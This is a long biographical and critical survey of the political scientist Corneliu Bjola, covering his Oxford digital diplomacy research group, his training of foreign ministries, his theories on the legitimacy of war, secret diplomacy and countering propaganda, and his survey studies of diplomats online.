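# Corneliu Bjola: career and scholarship on digital diplomacy

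## Education, Oxford posts and work with foreign ministries

Corneliu Bjola is a political scientist who studies how governments use digital technology to deal with one another and with foreign publics. He is Professor of Digital Diplomacy at the University of Oxford and head of the Oxford Digital Diplomacy Research Group, a small academic collaboration started in 2016. He began as a theorist of the legitimacy of war, then studied diplomacy and later digital diplomacy, and has more recently written about artificial intelligence. He also trains diplomats and has done so for more than a dozen governments.

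Digital diplomacy is the use of digital technologies, such as social media, video meetings and data analysis, in diplomacy. Examples include an embassy posting advice to stranded travellers and two delegations negotiating over video. Much of it is public diplomacy, in which a government communicates with foreign publics rather than with other governments. Foreign ministries, the government departments that run countries' diplomacy, usually carry it out. Bjola's papers call them MFAs, short for ministries of foreign affairs.

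Usage in the field is looser than these definitions suggest. Bjola and Ilan Manor, his former doctoral student, edited *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Diplomacy* (2024). According to its abstract, few works have clearly defined the term, although it is common among academics and diplomats. The handbook treats digital diplomacy as a practice, a process and a form of disruption.

### Education and early posts

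Bjola took an MA in European studies at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven in Belgium and an MPhil in international relations at Central European University, according to *Corneliu Bjola*, the University of Toronto's page on him as a former fellow. European integration was one of his early subjects, and one of his book chapters on it is a case study of Romania. In 2000 he held a research fellowship at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington. He received his PhD in political science from Toronto; *What's "In the Works" for Corneliu Bjola?*, a January 2017 profile by the University of Southern California's public diplomacy centre, gives the year as 2007.

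He taught at the University of Toronto and McMaster University, and from 2008 to 2010 held a postdoctoral fellowship at Toronto's Centre for Ethics, funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. While a fellow, he published his first book (2009), on when a decision to use force counts as legitimate, and was preparing a volume on argument in global governance with Markus Kornprobst. In his fellowship project, "The Deontology of Structural Change" (deontology is the theory of duties), he sought to explain which combinations of features in the international system make legitimate change possible. The University of Toronto describes him as a scholar of the ethics of global governance and does not mention digital technology.

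### Oxford and the professorship

Bjola next worked at the Oxford Department of International Development, first as University Lecturer and then as Associate Professor in Diplomatic Studies. His university biographies omit the year he arrived, but it must have been between 2010, when his Toronto fellowship ended, and 2014, when an Oxford committee on teaching with technology gave him its OxTALENT award for using social media apps to improve his students' learning. He was an associate professor by about then. E-IR, a website for students of international relations, gives him that title in its *Author profile* beside a May 2014 article, and the profile lists as work in progress a book on secret diplomacy that appeared in 2015. He is also a fellow of St Cross College, Oxford.

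At Oxford he teaches on the foundation course of the master's degree in global governance and diplomacy, as well as options on the diplomatic management of international crises and on diplomacy and international law. He was a visiting fellow at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2012 and at China Foreign Affairs University in 2016. He has co-edited the Routledge book series New Diplomatic Studies and been editor-in-chief of the Brill journal *Diplomacy and Foreign Policy*.

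Bjola turned to digital subjects gradually. An older profile from the Oxford Department of International Development, *Corneliu Bjola*, listed digital diplomacy first among his research interests, followed by cultural diplomacy, secret or back-channel diplomacy, crisis management, diplomatic ethics, breakthroughs in negotiation and the diplomacy of the European Union. The seminars he organised in 2016 and 2017 covered a still broader range, including the climate regime, trade negotiations between rich and poor countries, and race in international relations. In November 2017 the foreign secretary of Bangladesh spoke on the Rohingya crisis. The department's current profile, also titled *Corneliu Bjola*, lists only three research interests: digital diplomacy, the geopolitics of technology, and diplomacy that uses AI.

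The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's profile, *Corneliu Bjola*, lists him as a faculty fellow of the centre and a professorial lecturer at the Diplomatic Academy of Vienna. The latest contribution on that profile dates from February 2023. The author note for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Diplomacy* (2024), reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's, also lists both affiliations. His current Oxford profile lists neither, so it is safer to treat them as positions he held until about 2024 than as current ones.

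Bjola became a professor through Oxford's annual Recognition of Distinction exercise, in which the university gives that title to academics it already employs. Three of his colleagues in the department had become professors this way in January 2012, according to the department's *News* page. Robert Carlisle, a biomedical engineer and another fellow of St Cross, received the title in the same round as Bjola.

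Bjola was already an associate professor at Oxford when he became a full professor, and his new title names his field. The department's announcement, *Corneliu Bjola awarded first Professorship in Digital Diplomacy*, uses the word "post" and the phrase "the first ever Professorship in Digital Diplomacy at any university in the world". This wording could easily mislead readers into thinking that Oxford had founded a new chair and advertised it.

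The claim that Bjola is the world's first professor of digital diplomacy comes from the university. St Cross College repeated it in *St Cross Fellow becomes world's first Professor of Digital Diplomacy*, as did Bjola in his statement to the college, where he also said the field was "poised for radical transformation with the arrival of AI". Neither announcement compares Oxford with other universities. The claim is plausible for so narrow a field, but only Oxford and Bjola vouch for it.

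Bjola was awarded the title of Professor of Digital Diplomacy between late 2023 and late 2025. UK Parliament's *Professor Corneliu Bjola* lists him as Associate Professor of Diplomatic Studies on 25 October 2023, when he gave oral evidence to a parliamentary committee. By 11 November 2025 he was signing an essay with the new title. The award probably came after the handbook went to press, since its author note has the older title. Biographies that still use the older title are out of date.

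In that November 2025 essay, *Technology diplomacy and transforming the global order*, Bjola also distinguishes digital diplomacy from a newer term, tech diplomacy. Tech diplomacy deals with technology as a source of power between states and includes relations with technology companies. A foreign ministry practises digital diplomacy when it runs a social media campaign and tech diplomacy when it bargains over access to advanced chips. Bjola distinguishes both from science diplomacy, in which states use scientific expertise to cooperate on problems from climate change to particle physics. He regards tech diplomacy as "not simply an evolution, but a redefinition of diplomatic practice", because technology now shapes the international order.

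The newer label has brought him some recognition outside Oxford. In January 2026 he appeared in the Tech Diplomacy Global 50, a list of the people its compilers consider the world's most influential in technology policy and international cooperation. The department's notice, *Corneliu Bjola included in 2026 Tech Diplomacy Global 50*, links the listing to his research on emerging technologies and geopolitics. The Development Studies Association, a British scholarly body, passed on the news in DSA's *Our Aims and Objectives* (2026). The Tech Diplomacy Global Institute in Paris compiles the list, which also includes Malaysia's digital minister. The institute was founded in collaboration with UNESCO, according to the Malaysian outlet Twentytwo13 in *Tech Diplomacy Global 50 names Gobind among world's most influential leaders*.

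The University of the West Indies, which has a graduate on the list, notes in *Tech Diplomacy Global 50* that the list has exactly 25 women and 25 men, from five continents, and that its graduate appears under a Latin American category. So the institute was balancing sex and region, and the list is hardly a straight ranking. Bjola's inclusion is good evidence that people in this policy community know his name, but it doesn't measure his influence on any government.

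### The Oxford Digital Diplomacy Research Group

The Oxford group (DigDiploROx) started in 2016 with Bjola and two of his doctoral students, Ilan Manor and Jennifer Cassidy. On the group's page, *Oxford Digital Diplomacy Research Group*, the department still names only these three and describes the group as "an academic collaborative project". It is best understood as three researchers with a shared name and programme of events, rather than a research centre with a building and staff. Cassidy later became a lecturer in politics at St Peter's College, Oxford. Manor finished his doctorate in 2020 and is now a senior lecturer at Ben Gurion University of the Negev in Israel.

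Around 2018 the department described the group's research in an impact statement, *Advising on the use of digital diplomacy*. The group studied digital tools for consular help, crisis communication and public diplomacy, as well as technologies that had barely reached foreign ministries, including virtual reality, blockchain and AI. It also had a grant from the Philligence Fund to study disinformation and echo chambers, online circles in which people mostly meet views like their own. In June 2018 it held a workshop in Oxford on how diplomats might "fracture" echo chambers of hate to open a conversation with the people inside them.

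Events took up much of the group's early energy. Its page lists seventeen between January 2017 and 2019, nine of them in 2017 alone. Some were purely academic, such as a conference for doctoral students with the University of Southern California's centre and a workshop in Cardiff on social network analysis, a method for mapping who is connected to whom. Most brought in working diplomats. The best-known format was the ambassadors' forum, which the group ran in London with a different embassy as partner each time:

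- The Cypriot High Commission was the partner in March 2017, for what seems to have been the first of the series.
- In November 2017 the Latvian embassy co-hosted the second, where ambassadors from the North Atlantic region discussed big data and algorithms.
- The third, with the Slovak embassy in February 2018, took up the effect of new technologies on cultural diplomacy.
- Sweden's embassy was co-host of the fourth, in January 2019, on how strategic communication and digital diplomacy fit together.

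In December 2017 the group was also a partner in the Israeli foreign ministry's second digital diplomacy conference in Jerusalem, which drew diplomats from more than twenty foreign ministries. The next month it held a forum in Tokyo with the Israeli embassy. Other events took place at the United Nations in Geneva and at the Dutch foreign ministry's digital diplomacy camp in The Hague. Another, with the Canadian High Commission in London, covered relations between diplomats and the media. The London partners were mostly missions of small and middle-sized states, and none of the co-hosts was an embassy of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

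The group has also issued six working papers. Each of its three members published one in 2018: Bjola on the organisational culture of foreign ministries, Manor on the field's muddled terminology, and Cassidy on how diplomats signal to one another in a crisis that unfolds in real time. Bjola wrote the other three, on online hate speech and antisemitism (2020), the European Union's pursuit of digital sovereignty (2021), and AI in diplomatic crisis management (2022).

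The group's page lists no event after 2019 and no working paper after 2022, so its later activity has to be pieced together from other sources. Bjola and Manor published an article in *International Affairs* in 2022. On 22 February 2024, all three members spoke at the Oxford launch of the handbook, which Bjola hosted. His page on OxTalks, the university's calendar of talks, lists the launch and several other events he hosted that winter. At one, a counsellor from the French embassy spoke on science diplomacy. Another, on open-source intelligence (gathered from publicly available material), was convened by a different body, the GGD AI Research Group. A later version of the page adds a talk by Bjola on 10 February 2026. An undated University of Bucharest biography, which already gives his title as Professor of Digital Diplomacy, also lists him as head of the Oxford group.

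The three have kept working together and Bjola has kept the title, but the group may no longer have a programme of its own. The 2024 events took place under the department's name, and the group's most distinctive activity, a series of forums with embassies, appears to have ended in January 2019.

### Training, commissioned research and advice

Bjola works with governments in several ways that his biographies tend not to distinguish. Embassies or ministries help organise the co-hosted events described above, where diplomats listen and talk. He also trains ministry staff and produces reports on questions that ministries commission him to research.

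Training is the largest by number of clients. The Oxford Department of International Development lists sessions for foreign ministries and diplomatic academies (the schools where ministries train their diplomats) in thirteen countries: the United Kingdom, Germany, Greece, Georgia, Spain, Israel, Lithuania, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Armenia, Honduras, Bahrain and Romania. It adds the European Union to these, and six international organisations:

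- the United Nations Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR)
- the United Nations System Staff College
- the United Nations Population Fund
- the International Labour Organization
- the Commonwealth
- the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body for the digital economy

An older USC Center on Public Diplomacy profile of Bjola lists eight of the thirteen countries. Greece, Georgia, Saudi Arabia, Honduras and Bahrain were added later, so recent demand has come from the Gulf and smaller states as well as from Europe.

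The list is good evidence that Bjola has worked with many institutions, but it shows little about how much he did for each. It gives no dates and does not separate ministries from academies, and an afternoon's guest lecture would look the same as a course of several weeks. The American centre is vaguer still, calling him "a consultant or trainer" for the whole set. The UN System Staff College, which trains UN employees, provides some confirmation from the clients' side. Its website has carried a biography of him, UNSSC's *Corneliu Bjola*, since about 2020.

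The clearest piece of commissioned research is a study for Germany's Federal Foreign Office, "Role and Functionality of Strategic Communication and Digital Diplomacy in Selected Foreign Services". As the title indicates, it examined how several countries' diplomatic services organise this work, presumably so that the ministry could compare its own arrangements. The group presented the findings and discussed the final report with the ministry at a workshop in Berlin in 2019. Germany is the only government involved in every form of the group's work. Its foreign ministry had earlier held a workshop with the group on the use of networks in public diplomacy, and Germany is also on the training list.

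It is harder to tell whether any of this has changed how diplomats work, and most of the evidence comes from the department's impact statement. Lithuania is the strongest case in it, with a named ministry, a named product and a plausible route from the researchers to the officials. After exchanges with the group, the Lithuanian foreign ministry was drawing up recommendations on how its embassies should use social media during a crisis or a terrorist attack, and it had begun a pilot study of the country's digital diplomacy capabilities.

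The department gives less detail about its other examples. The British Foreign Office had asked the researchers for a segment on digital diplomacy in an open online course. In June 2018 communication directors and senior specialists from EU member states, EU institutions and candidate countries adopted the Vilnius Charter, a document on society's resilience to disinformation and propaganda. The department says the group "contributed to the adoption", which could mean drafting the text or speaking at the meeting. It also says the group helped several bodies to write reports or improve skills, among them the European Institute of Peace, the Diplomatic School of Armenia, the Club of Venice (a network of European government communicators) and the British government's training academy for digital services, but does not specify which kind of help each received.

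An academic department has reason to present its impact favourably, and this statement dates from only about two years after the group began. Most of the lectures and workshops it lists had already taken place, but the work closest to a ministry's own practice was unfinished. The Lithuanian recommendations were in preparation, the pilot study had only started, and the British Foreign Office was still putting together its online course. An account from the Lithuanian ministry of what its embassies did differently afterwards would be much stronger evidence of impact than a longer list of clients. The department's current profile of Bjola lists Lithuania among the thirteen countries where he has given training, but does not mention the recommendations or the pilot study.

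## Theoretical and ethical arguments in his books

Bjola has published nine academic books since 2009. He wrote one alone and another with Markus Kornprobst. The other seven are collections he edited with a colleague.

| Year | Title | Collaborator | Written or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Legitimising the Use of Force in International Politics* | none | written |
| c. 2010 | *Arguing Global Governance* | Markus Kornprobst | edited |
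| 2013 | *Understanding International Diplomacy* | Markus Kornprobst | written |
| 2015 | *Digital Diplomacy: Theory and Practice* | Marcus Holmes | edited |
| 2015 | *Secret Diplomacy: Concepts, Contexts and Cases* | Stuart Murray | edited |
| 2018/19 | *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* | James Pamment | edited |
| 2020 | *Digital Diplomacy and International Organizations* | Ruben Zaiotti | edited |
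| 2023 | *Digital International Relations* | Markus Kornprobst | edited |
| 2024 | *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Diplomacy* | Ilan Manor | edited |

In January 2026 his profile at the Oxford Department of International Development listed no book after the handbook. Other people wrote most of the chapters in the edited volumes, so Bjola's own arguments are in the 2009 book, his chapters and the journal articles he wrote alongside them.

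In much of that work, Bjola asks what could justify a government in doing something its own principles would normally rule out, such as going to war without clear legal authority or negotiating in secret. He tends to look for the answer more in how officials reason toward the decision than in its results.

### Deliberative legitimacy

Bjola first worked out his argument as a doctoral student in Toronto. *Legitimating the Use of Force in International Politics* (2005) starts from a gap in the United Nations Charter. The Charter lets a state use force to defend itself against an armed attack, or with the authority of the Security Council. It leaves unclear whether a state may strike first, rescue its citizens abroad or stop a massacre inside another country. It also doesn't specify how Council members should decide their votes. A resolution usually counts the same whether members back it because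 the case convinced them or because a large power threatened to cut off their aid.

Bjola's remedy draws on communicative action, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's term for talk aimed at agreement through reasons. Participants are prepared to change their minds, and they can challenge one another on whether a claim is true, whether the norm behind it is right and whether the speaker is sincere. In bargaining, by contrast, each side arrives with fixed preferences and trades. In rhetorical action, a government argues its own interest in the language of shared norms and does not intend to change its mind in response to the reply.

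Deliberative legitimacy, in Bjola's definition, is "the non-coerced commitment of an actor to obey a norm" that the parties reached through communicative action. To apply this to a proposed war, he sets three conditions:

- The facts behind the decision are truthful and as complete as the best available evidence allows.
- All interested parties can take part, with equal rights to make an argument or challenge one.
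- The participants show a genuine interest in reaching consensus by argument.

A war that fails all three is illegitimate even if a majority votes for it. If it meets only the first two, its supporters have a weak claim to legitimacy; a strong claim requires the third as well. Bjola intends this test to supplement international law, not replace it. The test doesn't require agreement, so a government that argues in good faith and meets only obstruction can still have legitimacy.

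His example of this is Kosovo in 1999. NATO bombed Yugoslavia without Security Council authorization, after fighting had killed almost 1,500 Kosovars and forced another 400,000 people from their homes. Bjola judges the justification accurate, since the UN secretary-general had reported much the same danger in December 1998. He finds the rival explanations weak because Germany was unlikely to start a war to avoid the cost of housing refugees, and the Senate had already acquitted President Clinton in the Lewinsky affair. He also considers the debate fairly balanced, since Yugoslavia's ambassador addressed the Council several times and Russia argued Yugoslavia's case. The Council voted twelve to three against a draft resolution condemning the bombing.

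On the third condition, he judges the Western powers separately from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France kept affirming Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, told both sides in the conflict to stop fighting, and discussed the monitors' reports with Russia and China. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, would not engage. He concludes that NATO's decision was legitimate.

The 2003 decision to invade Iraq meets none of the criteria. American investigators had found no banned weapons, and President Bush had repeated a claim about uranium from Africa despite doubts inside his own administration. Washington pressed Council members by threatening their aid, military bases and investment, and its officials were discussing when to attack rather than whether to do so. France and Russia, by contrast, said they could accept a compromise, even a multilateral intervention, if the weapons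 inspectors got more time.

Bjola himself raises the objection that states, including those on the Security Council, bargain and threaten rather than look for the better argument. Governments with a lot at stake seldom change their minds, and a strong state's arguments carry more weight than a weak one's. States also lack much of what Habermas calls a common lifeworld, the stock of shared norms that people in one society draw on when they argue.

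Bjola concedes much of this and expects power politics to remain the default for most states. But he thinks unclear rules push governments towards reasoning, because they still have to coordinate. He adds that acting alone had become expensive, as the Americans were finding in occupied Iraq. The UN and NATO also have enough shared rules and publicity to embarrass a government that argues in bad faith. He says power always affects who gets heard, so one should judge how far it spoils the agreement.

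The last reply is the good one because it makes communicative action a standard, which is useful even if everyone falls short of it. His own cases offer little evidence for his further claim that such reasoning is more common in world politics than scholars allow. He describes the Kosovo debate as dominated by strategic calculation, and nobody in it seems to have persuaded anybody. He defines legitimacy as resting on a commitment that the parties reached by argument, and in 1999 they reached none. Kosovo passes a looser test, which requires that the side that wanted to use force argued in good faith, but Bjola himself judges whether it did.

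Bjola's most detailed critic, Naomi Head, shares his Habermasian approach and grants that he asks the right question. She went through his analysis of the Kosovo debates point by point before setting out her own in *Justifying violence*. Her main complaint is about who got to speak. Kosovo's Albanians had no voice in the Council, and when it adopted its first resolution on the crisis, countries outside it could speak only after the vote. Much of the resolution's substance came from the Contact Group, made up of the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Head also objects that Bjola notices Russia's manoeuvres at the Rambouillet peace talks but not those of the Western powers, although critics have often said that the talks were slanted to leave no chance of a settlement.

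The point about the Albanians is hard to answer because Bjola himself requires all interested parties to participate. He notes that they did take part at Rambouillet. But NATO had already issued an activation order for air strikes by then, which is difficult to reconcile with calling the setting balanced while rating the Iraq case lower for coercion.

Bjola (2009) expanded the article into a book, *Legitimising the Use of Force in International Politics*, which kept both cases and has separate chapters on moral and legal legitimacy. In the article, he had passed over just war theory, the main ethical tradition on when and how to fight, as too remote from the politics in which leaders decide. His collection with Kornprobst then moved beyond war to argument in global governance, and Bjola contributed a chapter on public debate and crises between allies.

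### Secret diplomacy and dirty hands

If legitimacy depends on open argument, secret talks seem suspect. Bjola addressed this problem in *The ethics of secret diplomacy* (2013) and in a short essay for E-IR, *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem* (May 2014). Political theorists say politicians have dirty hands when they choose the lesser of two evils but still do something wrong. In diplomacy, the lesser evil is deception, and the greater evil it is meant to avoid may be a war.

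The essay defines secret diplomacy as international negotiation without public scrutiny. Secrecy protects negotiators from grandstanding and lets each side save face at home. It also breeds suspicion between countries and can lead negotiators to overestimate what they will be able to carry out once the public hears of the deal. Commentators often explain the failure of the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israelis and Palestinians this way.

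Bjola rejects the two usual ways of judging whether secret diplomacy is justified. The first holds that a good enough result justifies the secrecy. This would permit almost anything whenever a breakthrough seemed near, even though breakthroughs are uncertain and the one at Oslo was short-lived. The second is a fixed moral rule against deception. He objects that secret talks between enemies may be the way to make open talks possible, so a strict rule could perpetuate the secrecy it condemns.

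Bjola proposes judging each case of secret talks in its context, and the 2014 essay offers a four-point test. Negotiators should have carefully considered reasons to think that, without secret talks, the parties could slide into war or an existing war would drag on. They should know in advance which lines they will not cross. They should have reviewed the public channels and found them blocked. They also have to consider whether the venue, timing or choice of delegates could make matters worse.

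He illustrated the last point by saying that secret American talks with the Taliban would be unlikely to work on a date close to September 11. Five years later, President Trump called off a secret Camp David meeting with Taliban leaders that he had planned for three days before the anniversary.

The 2013 article is more abstract and deals with a harder case, the American programme of extraordinary rendition, in which officials secretly transferred terrorism suspects between countries. Bjola examines the reasoning of the people responsible and concludes that secret diplomacy is unjustifiable when they fail to appeal to relevant moral principles, misapply them to the case, and give too little thought to how their secrecy will affect diplomacy more widely.

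He is much less clear about whom the negotiators must answer to. None of the four points requires them to tell a parliament, a court or anyone else about the talks, and the people who choose secrecy apply the test to themselves. The public is involved mainly at the end. Bjola thinks openly negotiated agreements have greater legitimacy and a better chance of success, and he values back channels as a way to restart public talks. This gives negotiators a practical reason to consider how a deal will look once it is public, which is much weaker than a duty to account for it.

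The test also requires an estimate of how likely the greater evil is, although Bjola rejects the view that results justify secrecy partly because outcomes are uncertain. It is more useful as a checklist for cautious negotiators than for identifying reckless ones.

### Change management and the digital setting

Bjola's first book on digital diplomacy, *Digital diplomacy* (Bjola and Holmes, 2015), came out in the same year as the collection on secrecy. It brought together scholars and policy-makers around the idea that digital diplomacy is a form of change management in the international system, according to the Oxford Department of International Development's *New book*. Change management is a business term for steering an organisation through a disruption to the way it works. Holmes wrote the chapter that applies this idea to international politics, and Bjola wrote the introduction.

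Bjola and Holmes defined digital diplomacy by its function, as a form of change management, while other scholars were defining it by its tools. One had called it the conduct of diplomacy through networked technologies, and another pair had called it a state's use of social media to pursue its foreign policy goals and manage its image. An embassy that posts its ambassador's speeches online meets the first scholar's definition. Bjola and Holmes's definition focuses on whether the technology helps a foreign ministry cope with a shift in the world around it.

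This definition is a useful correction to counting embassy accounts, but it is very broad. Diplomats have always had to manage change, with or without computers, so it does little to distinguish digital diplomacy from other diplomacy. It also didn't settle the term's meaning, as Bjola and Manor observed nine years later that few works clearly defined it. Kesebir (2019), in *İnceleme*, a review published in Turkey, is more favorable, discussing the change-management approach and crediting the book with showing by example how traditional diplomacy changes into its newer form.

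By 2019 Bjola had shifted his attention from how diplomats use technology to how it changes the setting they work in. In *Public Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Bjola, Cassidy and Manor borrow from social informatics, the study of how information technologies and their social settings shape each other. People adapt a technology to their purposes, and their use of it changes the setting in which diplomats work, making some kinds of public diplomacy easier and others harder. A ministry may therefore have to deal with a platform's effects even if it doesn't use the platform.

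The medium itself is one example. Diplomats traditionally prefer polite, deliberately ambiguous text. Online they compete with a flood of other material, and users cope by responding to images and emotion, so a carefully balanced communiqué does badly.

Digital platforms also blur the line between domestic and foreign politics. This argument builds on the political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 description of negotiation as a game on two levels, in which leaders bargain with other governments while trying to satisfy groups at home. Social media let a foreign ministry appeal directly to its own citizens for support, as the Obama White House did over the Iran nuclear deal. They also let foreign governments reach the same citizens with the opposite message.

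Technology companies are the third influence. Denmark appointed the diplomat Casper Klynge ambassador to Silicon Valley after noticing that its national output in 2016 was smaller than Facebook's market value. The comparison is poor, since it sets a year's production against the total price of a company's shares. The appointment still supports the authors' argument, because a government changed whom it sends diplomats to.

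Much of the essay is forecasting, and some of its predictions have held up better than others. Its warning that a doctored video of a leader could disrupt negotiations was sensible. It also repeats an estimate that holographic telepresence would replace applications such as Skype by 2025. Skype closed that year, but its users moved to ordinary video calls.

### Propaganda and how to answer it

In *The "Dark Side" of Digital Diplomacy* (2024), Bjola wrote that the platforms that let an embassy reach millions of people abroad are just as useful to a hostile government. His work on this problem began with Pamment, a scholar of strategic communication. In *Digital containment* (2016), they adapted the Cold War policy of containment, by which the West tried to check Soviet expansion without fighting the Soviet Union directly. They recommended that the EU and NATO teach people to judge sources,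 make institutions more resilient, and tell a clear and consistent story of their own. These measures strengthen the defender, so that propaganda has less effect even if it continues.

For their later collection, *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* (2019), Bjola wrote a chapter on reflexive control, an idea from Soviet military theory. It means feeding an opponent information chosen so that he decides, apparently freely, to do what you want. A government hoping to keep a neighbour out of an alliance might spread stories that make membership look dangerous, so that the neighbour's voters reject it themselves. Bjola describes the digital version as a funnel with four layers, meant to help analysts gauge how far such a campaign reaches and distinguish it from ordinary political argument online.

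He suggests that the more actively a country responds to disinformation, the weaker the reflexive effect, and cites Britain and the Baltic states. These are only a few cases, and the Baltic states had reason to distrust Moscow long before social media, so their response may not be what protected them. Reflexive control is also hard to prove, because an analyst has to know what the sender wanted and what the target would otherwise have chosen. Howard Nothhaft, Pamment and two colleagues wrote another chapter, on the weaknesses that make Western democracies open to influence. The book's broader conclusion, according to the Oxford Department of International Development, is that governments must fit their responses to the political context that lets propaganda reach vulnerable audiences.

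In *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda* (2018), Bjola uses the idea of moral authority to address how actively a democracy may respond to propaganda. He treats moral authority as a kind of power, because other people give priority to the arguments of a government that has it. The government loses this advantage if it starts behaving like the propagandist. To keep it, the government has to show that it has suffered harm, that it is a fit body to respond and that its response is proportionate. Bjola notes a parallel with just war theory, which he had found of little use in 2005, though he thinks the comparison is limited.

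Showing harm requires being truthful about the evidence and careful about naming the culprit, since the owner of a social media account can easily hide. Bjola's model is Britain's response to the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer. The British government stated its case carefully and gave Russia a chance to explain.

Bjola argues that an actor's fitness to respond to disinformation depends on its accountability to the public, its integrity (doing what it claims to be doing) and its effectiveness. He applies these criteria to volunteers as well as governments. His examples include the EU's East StratCom Task Force and the Lithuanian Elves, some 5,000 volunteers who hunt for fake accounts and pro-Russian trolls.

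The last attribute is responsibility, which means matching the response to the attack. The harm from disinformation often shows only later, so he also takes account of how frequent it is:

- When disinformation is rare and its harm diffuse, a government should stick to defence, such as exposing false stories and teaching media literacy.
- When it is frequent and the harm plausibly serious, the government may act against the direct perpetrators.
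- When it is very frequent and great harm is reasonably certain, the government may also go after the decision-makers, even at some risk to people who bear no blame.

Bjola now goes well beyond digital containment. He says that defence alone cannot stop an adversary from attacking again, and he offers joint Western operations against the Islamic State's media outlets as an ethically plausible model for acting first. But he warns that such operations can lead to the profiling of whole communities and amplify the message they are meant to discredit.

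Frequency is the weak part of the scheme because one well-timed forgery can do more damage than thousands of posts that nobody believes. The essay's opening figures on how many Americans saw Russian disinformation before the 2016 election measure exposure, not harm. The most aggressive option also lets the injured government decide when great harm has become reasonably certain. Bjola relies on accountability to restrain it, but he concedes that there are "often no real checks" on how such bodies decide to react. He asks them to submit to public scrutiny but doesn't say who could make them do it.

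## Empirical studies of diplomats online

Bjola has also tested his ideas against evidence, usually with a co-author. In some studies he sorted and counted what governments post online, and in others he asked diplomats about their work.

### The Iran deal on Twitter

Bjola, Cassidy and Manor drew on Putnam's two-level game in 2019. Its central concept is the "win set", meaning all the international agreements that a government could get ratified at home. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win sets overlap. A large win set makes a deal more likely, but it also weakens the negotiator, because the other side can press for concessions knowing they would be ratified. A negotiator with a hostile legislature can refuse more credibly. The size of the win set depends on who has power at home and what they want, on the ratification rules, and on how leaders try to win support.

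Bjola and Manor (2018), in *Revisiting Putnam’s Two-Level Game Theory in the Digital Age*, asked how a government uses social media to enlarge its win set. They studied @TheIranDeal, a Twitter account the Obama White House opened in July 2015. Iran had just agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and Congress had sixty days to review the agreement. Bjola and Manor call this kind of campaign digital domestic diplomacy, meaning a government's use of digital platforms to build its own citizens' support for its foreign policy.

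They collected the account's tweets from three periods of eight or nine days: 216 from late July, 130 from late August and 52 from mid-September. They sorted these by argument, then looked at whether the White House changed its arguments in response to its audience and whether it talked with its followers.

The White House's arguments were much as Putnam's theory would predict. It warned that rejecting the deal would be dangerous, told hawks that the deal relied on "verification, not trust", and insisted that it covered only the nuclear programme. There is less evidence that the White House adjusted its arguments to the online response. By late August it had dropped its warnings about losing the ability to monitor Iran's nuclear sites, which had averaged 31 retweets in July, the fewest of any argument about the dangers of rejecting the deal. But it had also dropped the warning that Iran could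 enrich uranium in secret, which had averaged the most, at 109. Bjola and Manor call this partial support for their hypothesis, though the White House could as easily have been responding to the news.

The account rarely conversed with its followers. It invited them to three online discussions, one of them with Obama, but answered only two questions and never replied to a follower's criticism. It did rebut politicians, including the Speaker of the House and the Israeli government.

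The exchange with Israel is the best evidence for the claim that social media have changed Putnam's two-level game. Israel argued against the deal directly to Americans, and the White House answered Israel in front of the same audience. The British embassy in Washington held an online question-and-answer session to support the deal. Foreign governments have long tried to influence ratification in other countries, but they can now do it faster and without going through newspapers.

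Bjola and Manor go further and conclude that, by using social media in this way, "governments do build domestic support for their foreign policies". But they have no polls or congressional votes to show that tweets written to reassure hawks did so. They also studied a deal whose terms were already settled, so they couldn't observe the drawback of domestic support in Putnam's theory. If the White House had won over the public during the talks, Iran might have held out for better terms.

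### Hybrid or blended?

Bjola's subject changed with the pandemic, when diplomats who had treated online work as an extra had no other way to meet. For *The rise of hybrid diplomacy* (2022), he and Manor surveyed 105 diplomats about the change. They distinguish digital adaptation, which outside events force on a ministry, from digital adoption, in which diplomats choose a technology for a purpose. For example, moving talks to Zoom because the airports had closed was adaptation, while later deciding to hold preparatory rounds by video and save the travel budget for the final one would be adoption.

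Most respondents thought virtual meetings a poor substitute for physical ones, yet they strongly supported continuing to mix the two. Bjola and Manor call this mix hybrid diplomacy, in which each kind of meeting is supposed to strengthen the other. *Hybrid diplomacy*, an account from the Swiss university ZHAW, puts the number surveyed at 130 and adds that diplomats could read the mood of a virtual room but found it hard to build trust with people they had not met. The survey recorded what diplomats expected in the middle of an emergency, so it does not show what ministries later adopted.

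In *Virtual Venues and International Negotiations* (2022), Bjola and Michaela Coplen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, looked more closely at the negotiations themselves. They sent a 22-question survey to diplomats they knew, asked them to pass it on, and received 28 replies between September and November 2021. Nearly half of the respondents had taken part in more than fifty virtual sessions. Only a quarter were women, and 43% came from countries outside Europe and North America.

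The diplomats rated the usefulness of virtual venues at 3.39 out of 5 on average. Bjola and Coplen also asked the diplomats whether they could "read the room", for example by seeing who was paying attention and which issues mattered to whom.

| Could read the room | Diplomats | Rated virtual venues 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Partly | 12 | 10 |
| No | 11 | 7 |

Bjola and Coplen conclude that the better diplomats can read the room, the more effective they find the talks. They compare 54% with 25%, but both figures are shares of all 28 respondents, and the groups differ in size. Of the 17 respondents who could read the room at least partly, 15 (88%) rated the talks' effectiveness 3 or higher, as did 7 of the 11 (64%) who could not. With so few respondents, the difference could easily be due to chance.

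Their finding on tactics has a similar problem. They report that coercive approaches, such as stalling and threats, were more common online than persuasive ones, but they asked diplomats whether virtual venues had changed the use of each. Sixteen said yes for coercion and thirteen for persuasion, and some of the comments described a change for the better, with less personal antagonism on screen.

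The written answers are more useful than the percentages. Diplomats described colleagues who hid behind a switched-off camera, postponed meetings indefinitely or pretended the connection had failed. Some held printed pages up to the camera rather than send a sensitive document. Bjola and Coplen suspect that easy stalling favours whichever side needs a deal less, which could make unequal negotiations more unequal. It's a good hypothesis, but to test it they would need to know who stalled, against whom and what resulted.

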